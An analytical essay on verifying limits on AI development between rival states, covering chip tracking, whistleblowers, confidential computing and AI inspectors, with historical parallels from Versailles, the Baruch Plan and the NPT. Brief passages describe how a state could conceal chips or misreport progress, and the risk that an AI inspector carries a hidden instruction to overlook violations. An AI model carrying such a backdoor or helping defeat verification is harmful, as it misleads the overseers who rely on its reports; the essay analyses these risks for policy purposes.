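The search for secret sites would start at the chip factories. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, so inspectors would have few places to watch. They could follow random samples of new chips from the factory until they were destroyed. Chips that A already owned would be harder to trace.

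Even a very accurate count would leave many chips unaccounted for. Suppose A owns 10 million AI chips, which is plausible for a leading country, and B's inspectors can account for 99% of them. That leaves 100,000 chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that frontier development used close to hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, so the missing chips could have supported a project not far below the frontier of that time. If they were H100s, they would also exceed the estimated capacity of China's Horinger site.

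By late 2026, Colossus 2 had the capacity of about 1.1 million H100s. If a frontier training run used all of it for three months, 100,000 hidden H100s would need almost three years to do the same work. But A would probably hide its newest chips, each of which can do the work of two or more H100s, and 100,000 of them would need less than a year and a half.

How much this error matters depends on the limit. If each chip peaks at 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, 100,000 chips would take about seven hours to pass the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, and a little over a day to match the computation used for DeepSeek-R1. A low ceiling on training therefore requires a nearly perfect count of chips. If A had instead promised to keep to a ratio of 2.5 to 1, hiding 1% of its chips would raise it to about 2.53 to 1, which B could probably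 accept.

Inspectors could also check where chips are without visiting them. A trusted server would send a chip a message and time its signed reply. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 5 milliseconds can't be more than 500 kilometers from the server. This would expose chips that A had moved to an undeclared region, provided that nobody had copied the chips' signing keys. But a hidden chip may not reply at all, and A can say that it broke. Chips do wear out, so B would want to inspect any that A reports as broken.

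A hundred thousand H100s in one place need around 150 megawatts of electricity, as much as a small city. Satellites can see the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and infrared images can show the heat, but they can't give B a precise chip count. The top of the satellite-based range for Horinger was almost four times the bottom, even though everyone knew the site's location. A could also spread the chips over 50 buildings that used 3 megawatts each and looked like ordinary business data centers, or put them underground. Baker and colleagues point out that unusual construction has its own risks. For example, few companies know how to build a data center underwater, and any of their employees could reveal the project.

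### People who might talk

A secret project needs staff, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues counted the people credited on well-known models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If 287 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. If only 20 people knew, it would be 18%.

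A formal program could raise those odds without new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see what their company has declared, arranging regular in-person meetings with inspectors, and offering anonymity or money. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies, which could reveal evidence even from people who had no intention of reporting anything.

After a strike, an engineer at one of A's companies who used the program would be informing on her own government to the country it had attacked, and A might call that treason. She would be safer reporting to a neutral body, under a law that A had passed in advance. Some employees might be willing to report violations. More than 1,300 have already asked the US government to prepare to slow automated AI research, though reporting a violation to foreigners would be a much bigger step.

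Automation also weakens the method when B needs it most. As AI systems take over research, fewer people have to know what the systems are working on, and in a full intelligence recursion almost nobody would. Baker and colleagues mention the idea of training automated engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it. A could remove that training, but somebody would have to do it, and that person might talk.

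B can also spy on A. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is easier for China, because American laboratories have lax security while Chinese ones work closely with a government that watches its own people. That asymmetry helps the target if the United States is the coercer. But the article also warns that monitoring a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets to reach superintelligence first. A would therefore have some reason to treat B's spies as thieves and tighten its security, which could leave B less certain than before that A is holding back.

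### Progress that a chip count misses

B could not tell how fast A was advancing even from a perfect count of A's chips, because better methods let the same chips do more. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it surprised American officials who had been following China's computing power closely. If A froze its hardware at 10 units and better software doubled what each unit could do every year, A would have the equivalent of 40 units after two years, as much as hardware growth alone would have given it without the limit.

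The best recent evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on training, staffing and AI use. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

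Anthropic did not have a fixed stock of chips, so these figures don't show how fast a laboratory would advance under a hardware limit. They do suggest that a growing share of progress would come from research by AI systems, which a chip count can't measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation of METR's estimate puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. If that is roughly right, B would have much less time to notice a violation and respond.

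B could ask A to report its pretraining loss regularly. This figure measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so it would give B some idea of how fast A was progressing without revealing A's methods. But A could report the loss of an older model and keep its best one secret.

METR's visit also gives an idea of how well inspection might work under good conditions. Anthropic had invited the evaluators and given them a lot of private data, but they still said they would not be surprised if the true rate was as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one. When they compared models from all developers, not just Anthropic, they got 1.4 times. An inspector trying to establish whether A had slowed down by half could easily end up with a range too wide to tell.

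Anthropic and METR also disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report discussed the models it had in mid-July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If a cooperative company and its invited evaluators can read the same evidence differently, two hostile governments will probably disagree about when an intelligence recursion has begun.

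Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement because they haven't seen most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what the evaluators found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was able to publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. B would have to decide whether to rely on a similar summary for its security, and A would have the same reason as Anthropic to withhold more detail.

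### What inspections give away

According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, a state will accept a limit only if it can see enough of its rival's arms to know that the rival is complying. But that much inspection may also expose weaknesses that make the rival easier to attack. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection reveals enough to satisfy one side without endangering the other. Coe and Vaynman argue that often no such level has existed, and that this explains why states keep paying for arms races they would prefer to avoid. Their cases are Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War.

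Suppose inspectors who visited A's data centers once a year would catch 40% of violations, and inspectors stationed there permanently would catch 85%. B needs to catch more than 80%, so it asks for permanent inspectors. Within a few months, those inspectors would learn how the cooling and backup power worked, which doors had guards and which software ran the building. By coercing B, A has just given it a strong motive to use that knowledge against A. If A will accept only yearly visits, the two sides will reach no agreement, even though both might prefer one to an open race.

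Baker and colleagues think states can manage the risk that a rival will use declarations as target lists. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar risk, and they suggest that deterrence and shielding could protect data centers. But the two superpowers had not recently bombed each other. Still, the location of a large data center is rarely secret, so A would give up little by declaring it. Harack and colleagues point out that, in general, inspection does no extra harm if a rival's spies already know everything it would reveal. A would mainly need to protect the details of its sites and the methods its laboratories use to make progress.

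Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction might even welcome some of this exposure, since they want data centers to remain open to attack. Under their theory, A holds back partly because B knows A's weak points. But A's generals would probably find the exposure hard to accept in the week after they had sent the drones.

B has reason to fear inspections too. If both states pause, A will want its own inspectors in B's data centers, and they could help A plan the next strike. The UN inspections in Iraq after 1991 show that this fear can be justified. The Washington Post reported in March 1999 that American intelligence services had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in the inspection teams over three years to listen to the Iraqi military, without the knowledge of the UN agency in charge. When the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, their targets included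 the security services that protected Saddam Hussein. Critics, including the former inspector Scott Ritter, said information gathered through the inspections had helped to choose the targets.

Harack and colleagues cite research which found that Saddam obstructed inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his security apparatus worked. Outsiders found it hard to tell this from hiding weapons. If A kept inspectors out of a military data center, B would likewise find it hard to tell whether A was only protecting war plans or was hiding a forbidden project.

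A state can also avoid the problem by doing without inspections, but then it has no way to detect cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, partly because inspectors would have learned trade secrets from ordinary biotechnology companies. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons program while it was a party to the convention.

### Inspectors that report only a verdict

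The trade-off would be milder if inspectors could learn only whether A was complying. Software could make this possible because, unlike a human inspector, it can erase what it has examined. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran jointly inspected code on private data from more than one organization. Each organization could trust the result without seeing the others' data. The demonstration used confidential computing, a feature of some AI chips that keeps data encrypted while an approved program works on it.

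Harack thinks this is good enough for commercial models but would not bet on it against the United States or China. For more sensitive work, he and his colleagues propose a neutral data center that both states would build and guard together. It would work like this:

1. As A's chips run, approved hardware produces a short code for each batch of data. The code reveals nothing about the data, but A can't later substitute different data without the codes failing to match.
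2. A brings the encrypted data to the neutral site, where the computers confirm that it matches the codes.
3. B's tests run on the data. They can remain secret, so A can't prepare a model to pass them.
4. Only the result leaves the building.

Fixed tests can miss a violation that their designers didn't foresee. Baker and colleagues suggest using AI systems as inspectors, which could follow up anything suspicious, report yes or no, and have their memories erased. In 2025 they were unsure when AI would be capable and reliable enough. Ability is a smaller obstacle now, but B also has to trust the inspector. If A's companies make the best models, B would worry that a model from A had a hidden instruction to overlook A's violations, and A would have the same worry about any model from B. The two states could run one inspector each and treat a disagreement as a reason to look further.

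A bare verdict also has limited value in a dispute. If the inspector reports a violation and A denies it, B can't show other governments the evidence, because the system was designed to keep it secret. B could still withdraw from the agreement or retaliate, but it would have trouble persuading anyone else to join in. The neutral data center also can't find a secret site, because it handles only data that A supplies.

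### Who should inspect, and when?

A neutral agency would ease some of the suspicion. A would be more willing to admit inspectors who didn't answer to the government it had just attacked, and B would be less afraid that inspectors were choosing targets for A. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the agency's methods to see which might carry over to AI.

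Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, not through its own work. An AI agency would probably depend on the same sources, and the best of those agencies might be A's. In Iraq, a similar dependence on equipment and staff from member governments made the espionage possible. The agency that took over the inspections in 1999 employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments. This reduced the problem but also cut the agency off from some of the best intelligence. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which B's own verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

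The two states could also introduce inspections in stages. A might begin by declaring its total number of chips and letting a neutral agency check a few sites at random. If B did not retaliate, A could then allow monitoring devices in its largest data centers, and later tests on its models. When inspectors found something ambiguous, they could ask for an explanation before demanding a closer look or a temporary shutdown. A would reveal more at each stage as the risk of retaliation fell. But B would be least able to detect cheating in the first months, when its own program was weakest and A had the most to gain from cheating.

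Delaying inspectors' access to records has a similar drawback. A could protect its secrets by showing inspectors only records at least six months old, since the methods in them would be less useful to a competitor. But at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, six months of work equals about a year of work at the earlier rate, so a violation could be decisive before B was allowed to see the records of it.

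A and B would do best to agree on inspections before any strike, because the inspection technology takes time to install. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Whistleblower programs would be ready before any of the hardware.

| Method | Time needed | Main cost or difficulty |
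|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Little preparation | Uncertain results, and fewer people to ask as AI takes over research |
| Devices attached to existing chips | Perhaps several months to design and build, and at least a year of work before full-scale use | As many as one device per chip, so possibly millions |
| New security features inside chips | Several years | May require replacing chips already in use |

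Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They found far less funding for the research, with $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading approach and a 2025 announcement of an expected $2–10 million more for this and related hardware.

In the running example, A's strike sets B back by one year. If work on the monitoring devices begins only after the strike, B could have to rely on satellites, spies and informants for that whole year, so A's limit would be hardest to check during the period it was supposed to cover.

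A could start earlier, without waiting for B, by funding the devices, testing them in its own data centers and publishing the designs for B's engineers to examine. It could also keep its AI data centers away from secret military equipment, as Harack and colleagues advise, so that later inspections would expose less. A state that planned to dominate might do all this too, since it could still refuse to switch the devices on. But once the devices were installed, a refusal would be obvious, and A could no longer say that inspections would take years to arrange.

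## Did promises of general disarmament work in 1919 and 1946?

Until inspections are working, A can offer B little more than a promise to restrain itself later. Stronger states made promises of that kind after both world wars. In 1919 the Allies told Germany that its disarmament would make their own possible, and in 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once international controls were operating. The Allies never agreed on a general reduction of arms, and the American offer never took effect.

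### Germany goes first

When Germany asked for peace in October 1918, it accepted President Woodrow Wilson's Fourteen Points as the basis for a settlement. The fourth called for guarantees, "given and taken", that nations would reduce their armaments to the lowest point consistent with domestic safety. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968) concludes that this implied a reciprocal obligation, though nobody raised disarmament as a separate issue in the notes that led to the armistice.

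The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to an army of 100,000 volunteers and denied it tanks, poison gas, submarines and military aircraft. The Allies opened Part V of the treaty, which contained these limits, by stating that Germany accepted them to make possible "the initiation of a general limitation of the armaments of all nations" (text reproduced in Harvard Law School's *Versailles Treaty*, 1919).

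German delegates offered to abolish conscription if other states did the same within two years, according to the U.S. State Department's *Effectives and cadres of the German Army*. The Allies replied in June 1919 that their demands were "first steps" toward a general reduction of armaments, but that Germany had forced the growth of armaments and must disarm "in advance of the Allied and Associated Powers". They said they would open negotiations on a general scheme immediately, and that its success would depend largely on how well Germany met its own obligations. The Spectator (1919), a British weekly, summed up their reply with an old French retort to opponents of the death penalty, which held that murderers should stop killing first.

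The Allies took on their own obligation in Article 8 of the Covenant of the League of Nations. Members recognized that peace required them to reduce armaments to "the lowest point consistent with national safety". The Council would draw up plans, but each government could decide whether to accept them. A Japanese delegate had changed "domestic safety" to "national safety" and nobody objected, although a country needs a much larger army to deter its neighbors than to keep order at home.

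According to Burns and Urquidi, the French delegate Léon Bourgeois asked for a way to verify every member's armaments. Wilson answered that no nation would consent to such control, and that the "only method" was to trust the members' good faith. The commission drafting the Covenant rejected the French amendment by 12 votes to 3.

The Allies didn't extend the same trust to Germany. Their inspectors could go anywhere in the country as often as they liked, and Germany paid for the inspections. *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992) counts 33,381 inspections between 1919 and 1927. The inspectors paid informers up to 2.5% of the value of any hidden weapons they revealed, and found 600 concealed gun barrels at one plant in Saxony. A general inspection in the mid-1920s found that Germany had complied in about 95% of cases.

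The promise of general disarmament probably had little to do with that record. Germany's parliament accepted the treaty under threat of invasion and a continuing blockade, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Versailles Treaty Military Clauses* (1919). Tanner writes that Germany visibly sped up its disarmament in 1921, after the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, its main industrial region.

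### The conference of 1932

The League's disarmament conference opened in Geneva in February 1932, more than twelve years after the Allies had promised immediate negotiations. By then Britain had ended conscription and cut its army to about its prewar size, but France still had a conscript army several times as large as Germany's. Tanner blames the delay on a French policy of "security first, disarmament later", which he says blocked the League's efforts for a decade. France had some reason for this policy, since Germany had more people and more industry, and an American promise to defend France had lapsed when the Senate failed to approve it.

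At Geneva, Germany asked for one system of disarmament that would apply equally to every country. In April the American delegation proposed abolishing the weapons most useful for attack. President Hoover had agreed to give up tanks, heavy mobile artillery and poison gas, all of which the Allies had already denied to Germany. The French attacked the plan the next day. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, thought France would not agree to any reduction until other countries had somehow met its demand for security, according to a summary of his telegram in the U.S. State Department's *List of Papers*. The Americans made exceptions too. Their War Department was "unalterably opposed" to any limit on the size of coastal guns.

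Germany left the conference that summer. It agreed to return after joining Britain, France, Italy and the United States in a declaration on December 11 that Germany should have equality of rights "in a system which would provide security for all nations". France could read this as putting security first, and Germany could read it as putting equality first. Within two weeks, the Horowhenua Chronicle's *German Equality* (1932) reported that Germany would insist that the others disarm to its level and would otherwise regain its freedom of action. Three days before Adolf Hitler replaced him as chancellor, Kurt von Schleicher announced that Germany would never sign anything that gave victors and vanquished different rights, according to the Hawera Star's *Condition by Germany* (1933).

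In October 1933 Britain, France and the United States backed a plan that began with a trial period of about four years. The heavily armed powers would not have to disarm during that period, while states tested a system of supervision. The British foreign secretary presented the plan on October 14, and Hitler announced the same day that Germany was leaving both the conference and the League. He probably wanted to leave anyway, but the plan made it easy, since Germany would have had to wait again before anyone else disarmed.

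### Did the broken promise cause German rearmament?

German officers began rearming too early for the broken promise of general disarmament to have been their reason. Tanner dates their secret planning to 1920, under General Hans von Seeckt, and they later trained with forbidden tanks and aircraft in the Soviet Union. Hitler did not need the grievance either. Within days of taking office, he told his generals that he meant to rebuild the army and conquer land in the east, and French disarmament would only have made that easier.

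Burns and Urquidi write that the sense of injustice over the promise later served as "a rationalization for German rearmament". Tanner gives the broken promise more weight. He blames the failure to build a stable postwar order more on the League members' inability to disarm in turn than on Germany's forced disarmament. He also argues that German leaders felt permanently exposed to coercion and saw illegal rearmament as their only answer. They had good evidence for that fear after January 1923, when French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr over unpaid reparations and Germany could not stop them.

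These judgments are easier to reconcile if we separate the promise's effect on German officers from its effect on the other powers. Seeckt's officers would probably have cheated anyway, but they could not achieve much while other countries were willing to enforce the treaty. Tanner thinks that even if Germany had mobilized every illegally trained soldier, its army would have been smaller than France's active forces and lacked heavy weapons. Germany could rearm on a scale that mattered only if the other powers let it.

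Burns and Urquidi believe that the broken promise of general disarmament did much to prepare people, especially in Britain and America, for Germany's renunciation of the military terms of the Treaty of Versailles. When Hitler restored conscription in March 1935 and announced an army of 36 divisions, the League's Council condemned him but did nothing to stop him. Three months later, Britain agreed to let Germany build a fleet up to 35% the size of the British fleet.

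A might therefore lose more support from its allies than from B if it breaks a promise to limit its own AI. B may never have believed the promise, but A's allies may have agreed to help enforce the limit on B because of that promise.

The naval powers did better at the Washington conference of 1921–22, where the United States opened by offering to scrap 30 of its large warships, some still under construction. Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to keep battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. Each country scrapped ships on a schedule and kept a navy that could respond if another country cheated. Battleships were also hard to hide. The treaty expired at the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice to end it. It had covered only part of each navy, and Japan had come to resent its smaller share.

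### Controls first or bombs first?

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of the country's wartime research, had warned in 1944 that the United States and Britain would stay ahead for at most three or four years, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb. They thought only international agreements could protect against the arms race that would follow.

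American officials worked out such an agreement in the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which owed most to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants. Inspectors would not have to guess whether a country meant to use its plant for electricity or for bombs, because any such plant under national control would break the rules. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so a state that seized the ones on its territory would not gain a large lead. The report did not say when the United States would have to stop making bombs.

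The financier Bernard Baruch presented the official American version to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14. He told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Baruch 1946, *The Baruch Plan*). He had added severe punishments for violators, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them.

Baruch also proposed a sequence, which the Australian foreign minister relayed to his government in a cable (Evatt, in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*). States would first agree on a system of control, put it into effective operation and establish punishments for violations. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after those steps, and the authority would then have full information on how to produce atomic energy.

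Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, reversed this order five days later. He proposed a convention that would ban the use and production of atomic weapons and require states to destroy their stocks within three months. Each state would punish violators on its own territory, and the commission would work out further controls later. Baruch's order would have left the United States with its bombs while inspectors searched the Soviet Union. Gromyko's would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

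The United States kept making bombs while the delegates talked. It had about nine in the middle of 1946 and about 50 two years later. In July 1946 it exploded two at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to test their effect on warships. It had planned the tests before Baruch spoke and invited Soviet observers, but the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* wrote that the first explosion had undermined belief in American talk of atomic disarmament. That month Gromyko asked why nations should stockpile atomic weapons if all of them agreed to use atomic energy only for the benefit of mankind, according to *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report on Papers Past.

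The tests broke no American promise, since Baruch's plan did not yet require the United States to stop anything. But this also made the plan weak reassurance, because a United States that meant to keep its monopoly forever would have made the same offer and run the same tests.

Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made a related criticism in a letter to President Truman that July. He complained that the plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium resources and give up its research at once, while the United States would share its knowledge only when it was satisfied, a condition with no objective standard. Truman dismissed him in September, after Wallace publicly criticized American policy toward the Soviet Union.

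Gromyko had no better answer on enforcement. According to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, he said in August that the importance of inspection "was greatly exaggerated" and that the only guarantee was cooperation among nations. Wilson had given Bourgeois almost the same answer in 1919.

On December 30 the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called it historic, but expected Gromyko to oppose the plan's veto ban in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had a veto. The plan got no further.

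Baruch had a good argument against the veto, because a great power that could block its own punishment would have little to fear from the rules. But the Soviet Union also had a good reason to keep its veto, since it had just been heavily outnumbered in the commission's vote. Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind the earlier report, thought the quarrel was unnecessary because if a great power seriously violated the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules were.

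### Would Stalin have refused any terms?

Many historians doubt that the order of events mattered, because they think Stalin was determined to have a bomb. He ordered an all-out effort to build one within two weeks of the attack on Hiroshima. The first Soviet reactor started up on December 25, 1946, five days before the commission voted. Baruch's plan would have put that reactor under international control and opened a very secretive country to foreign inspectors. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely. Its editors say they did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or desirable.

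The Soviet position softened in January 1952, when the Soviet Union proposed that the ban and strict international control take effect at the same time, according to a US government summary in ICAAD's collection of nuclear documents. But the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in August 1949 and now had its own weapons, so the proposal no longer meant staying defenseless against an American monopoly. The concession is therefore weak evidence of what Stalin would have accepted in 1946.

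Stalin probably would have refused any terms that stopped his program while Americans still knew how to make bombs, and they would have kept that knowledge even if they had destroyed every bomb at once. Truman told Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm. Because both leaders were so reluctant, a better sequence of steps might not have produced an agreement either, so the failure of 1946 is only weak evidence that Baruch's sequence was to blame.

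A better offer could still have been useful. Because Baruch asked the Soviet Union to give up so much first, even a Soviet government that sincerely wanted disarmament had reason to refuse, and other countries could learn little from the refusal. If the United States had stopped making bombs for six months and canceled the Bikini tests while negotiators worked on inspections, it would have kept its existing bombs and its lead, and Stalin would have had one less excuse to refuse. A's offer of a joint halt would similarly test B's sincerity.

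### Whose turn comes first?

In 1919 and 1946, unlike at Washington, the stronger side left its own restraint until last and made it depend on the other side's behavior.

| | Versailles | Baruch Plan | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves first | Germany | All states, by accepting controls | All parties, on a shared schedule |
| When the stronger side must act | No date | Once controls are working | On fixed dates |
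| What the others can do if it doesn't | Rearm, in breach of the treaty | Appeal to an authority without an army | Stop scrapping and build ships |

Because their promise had no date, the Allies could always say it was too soon to disarm. They had made their own reductions depend on "satisfactory" German performance, which they judged themselves. When inspectors found 95% compliance, the Allies treated the missing 5% as a reason to keep troops in the Rhineland. The Baruch Plan would have raised the same problem, because inspectors can nearly always find something left to improve. If A promises to cap its training once B's pause is "adequately verified", B should ask who judges the verification and what happens if they never find it adequate.

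B also needs a way to respond if A does nothing when its turn comes. Germany's only remedy was to rearm, which made it the violator. By the time it could show that the Allies weren't going to disarm, it had already destroyed most of the weapons that might have given it leverage. An enforceable promise would have loosened Germany's limits automatically if the others missed a deadline. The German delegates' two-year condition was a crude version of this, and the Allies refused it.

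States can reduce the risk of going first by disarming in steps. Suppose a state would lose 12 units if it disarmed completely while its rival stayed armed. If the two take turns disarming in six equal steps, neither is ever more than one step ahead, so each risks about 2 units at a time and can stop if the other does. This worked reasonably well for battleships, because countries had many of them and could scrap them gradually.

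Reciprocal disarmament would have been harder in 1946 because the two sides would have been giving up different things. The Soviet Union could not make a plant secret again after inspectors had seen it, but the United States could resume making bombs if it kept its factories. If the agreement had collapsed halfway, the Soviet Union would have exposed its program to the only country able to bomb it. That was a reason for the United States to go first with a reversible concession, such as halting production.

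American officials could reply that they could not see Soviet progress, and the outcome supports them. In July 1949, weeks before the first Soviet test, American intelligence estimated that the test would most likely come in mid-1953. An American halt that relied on this estimate would have lasted too long. A limited halt with an expiry date would have carried less risk, and the United States could have renewed it if the Soviet Union had begun admitting inspectors.

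If A had just struck B's AI program, it would be in a similar position. A could restart a training run it had paused, but once A learned the layout of B's data centers, B could not undo that. A therefore has a good reason to pause first, for long enough to negotiate inspections, and to announce in advance the date the pause will end if B refuses them. A state seeking dominance could also pause for that long without losing much, so B would learn little about A's aims from the pause. But B could begin to comply without falling further behind, which neither the Allies in 1919 nor Baruch in 1946 offered the other side.

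## Has disarmament by nuclear powers made their demands on others more credible?

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, five countries keep their nuclear weapons but promise to negotiate about giving them up, again with no deadline. The other members promise never to acquire any. The United States has since used diplomacy, sanctions and force to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and it has dismantled most of its own warheads.

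If those cuts made American demands more credible, targets might have complied more often, believed more readily that American aims were limited, or met less sympathy from other governments. One of these outcomes can occur without the others. In 2002, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, the American official John Bolton accused Cuba, without substantiation, of having a biological weapons program. *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony* (Shaw, 2022), a review of a book by the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons, says Bolton's threat apparently coerced Cuba into joining the NPT after more than thirty years outside it. Cuba complied out of fear, and it had no nuclear weapons program to give up.

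### What Article VI promises

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested weapons before 1967. The other members accept inspections and gain access to civilian nuclear technology. Many of them regard Article VI as the other part of what they were promised in return. It commits every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament under international control.

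Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no deadline for disarmament and no number of warheads. It also gives the other members no remedy if the talks fail. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the duty includes bringing negotiations to a conclusion, but no court can make the five recognized nuclear powers do so.

Its wording also leaves room to argue about who has to act first. New Paradigms Forum's *“Minimum Deterrence” and Nonproliferation* notes that in 1995 the members called full compliance and universal membership essential to the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons. On that reading, nonproliferation comes before disarmament, much as Baruch had wanted in 1946. The essay criticizes many governments for later making nonproliferation depend on nuclear cuts instead.

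In 1995, when the treaty's original 25-year term ran out, the members without nuclear weapons had their best chance to insist on a deadline for disarmament. Instead they extended the treaty indefinitely. Reif (2013) finds it hard to imagine they would have agreed if the nuclear powers had denied any obligation to disarm. In 2000 the five nuclear powers accepted a list of thirteen practical steps, which included bringing a ban on all nuclear tests into force. The US Senate has never approved that ban, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

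The nuclear powers have cut the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now. But New START, the last treaty limiting the two biggest arsenals, expired on February 5, 2026. It had capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic weapons each, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year, though without verification. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts that Donald Trump told a reporter this "sounds like a good idea to me". But the treaty ended without an American response, Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The two countries also lost the inspections and data exchanges through which each had learned about the other's forces.

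Less than three months later, the NPT's members met in New York for their eleventh review conference, the third in a row to end without agreement. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that American delegates insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

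The five nuclear powers quarreled about one another's arsenals but worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their weapons. The final draft included only a request that they hold "constructive dialogue" that might lead to arms control talks later. China's delegate rejected an American proposal for talks among all five, calling it an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to shift its responsibilities onto others. A much weaker rival of A might respond the same way to an offer of equal limits on AI.

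### A test ban and a question for Moscow

In 1963 the United States explored coercing China while negotiating a nuclear test ban that would also bind itself. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, reconstruct the episode from declassified documents. President Kennedy told the National Security Council in January that the primary purpose of a test ban was to "halt or delay" a Chinese bomb. The Pentagon then asked the military chiefs how to make China sign a ban. Their options ranged from propaganda and blockade to air attacks on nuclear sites and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon.

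The chiefs thought using overt force was unrealistic, because China might sign the treaty under pressure and then ignore it. They expected military measures to work better with Soviet help. On July 15, Kennedy instructed his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to ask whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear program or accept American action against it. Historians still argue about whether Kennedy had bombing in mind. Khrushchev wasn't interested and said nuclear weapons would make China more restrained.

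Kennedy had also raised the possibility of giving up a planned NATO nuclear force that the Soviet Union disliked. This would have been a real American concession, but it was meant to win Soviet cooperation, including against China, and it offered China nothing.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which Harriman brought home, prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The same rule applied to every signatory but burdened them very unequally. The United States and the Soviet Union had already exploded hundreds of bombs above ground and could continue testing underground. China had not yet tested anything and, if it signed, would have had to master underground testing before it had a bomb.

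Chen Yi, China's foreign minister, told Pakistan's ambassador on August 12 that the treaty "is targeted against us" and would create an American and Soviet monopoly, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai, Vice Premier Chen Yi* (1963). Chen was trying to talk Pakistan out of signing, so he may not have been candid, even in private. But he was right that the treaty was aimed at China. Three days later the State Department rejected a Chinese charge of collusion with Moscow, NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge* reported. There was no joint plan against China because Khrushchev had refused, but Kennedy had asked him for one a month earlier.

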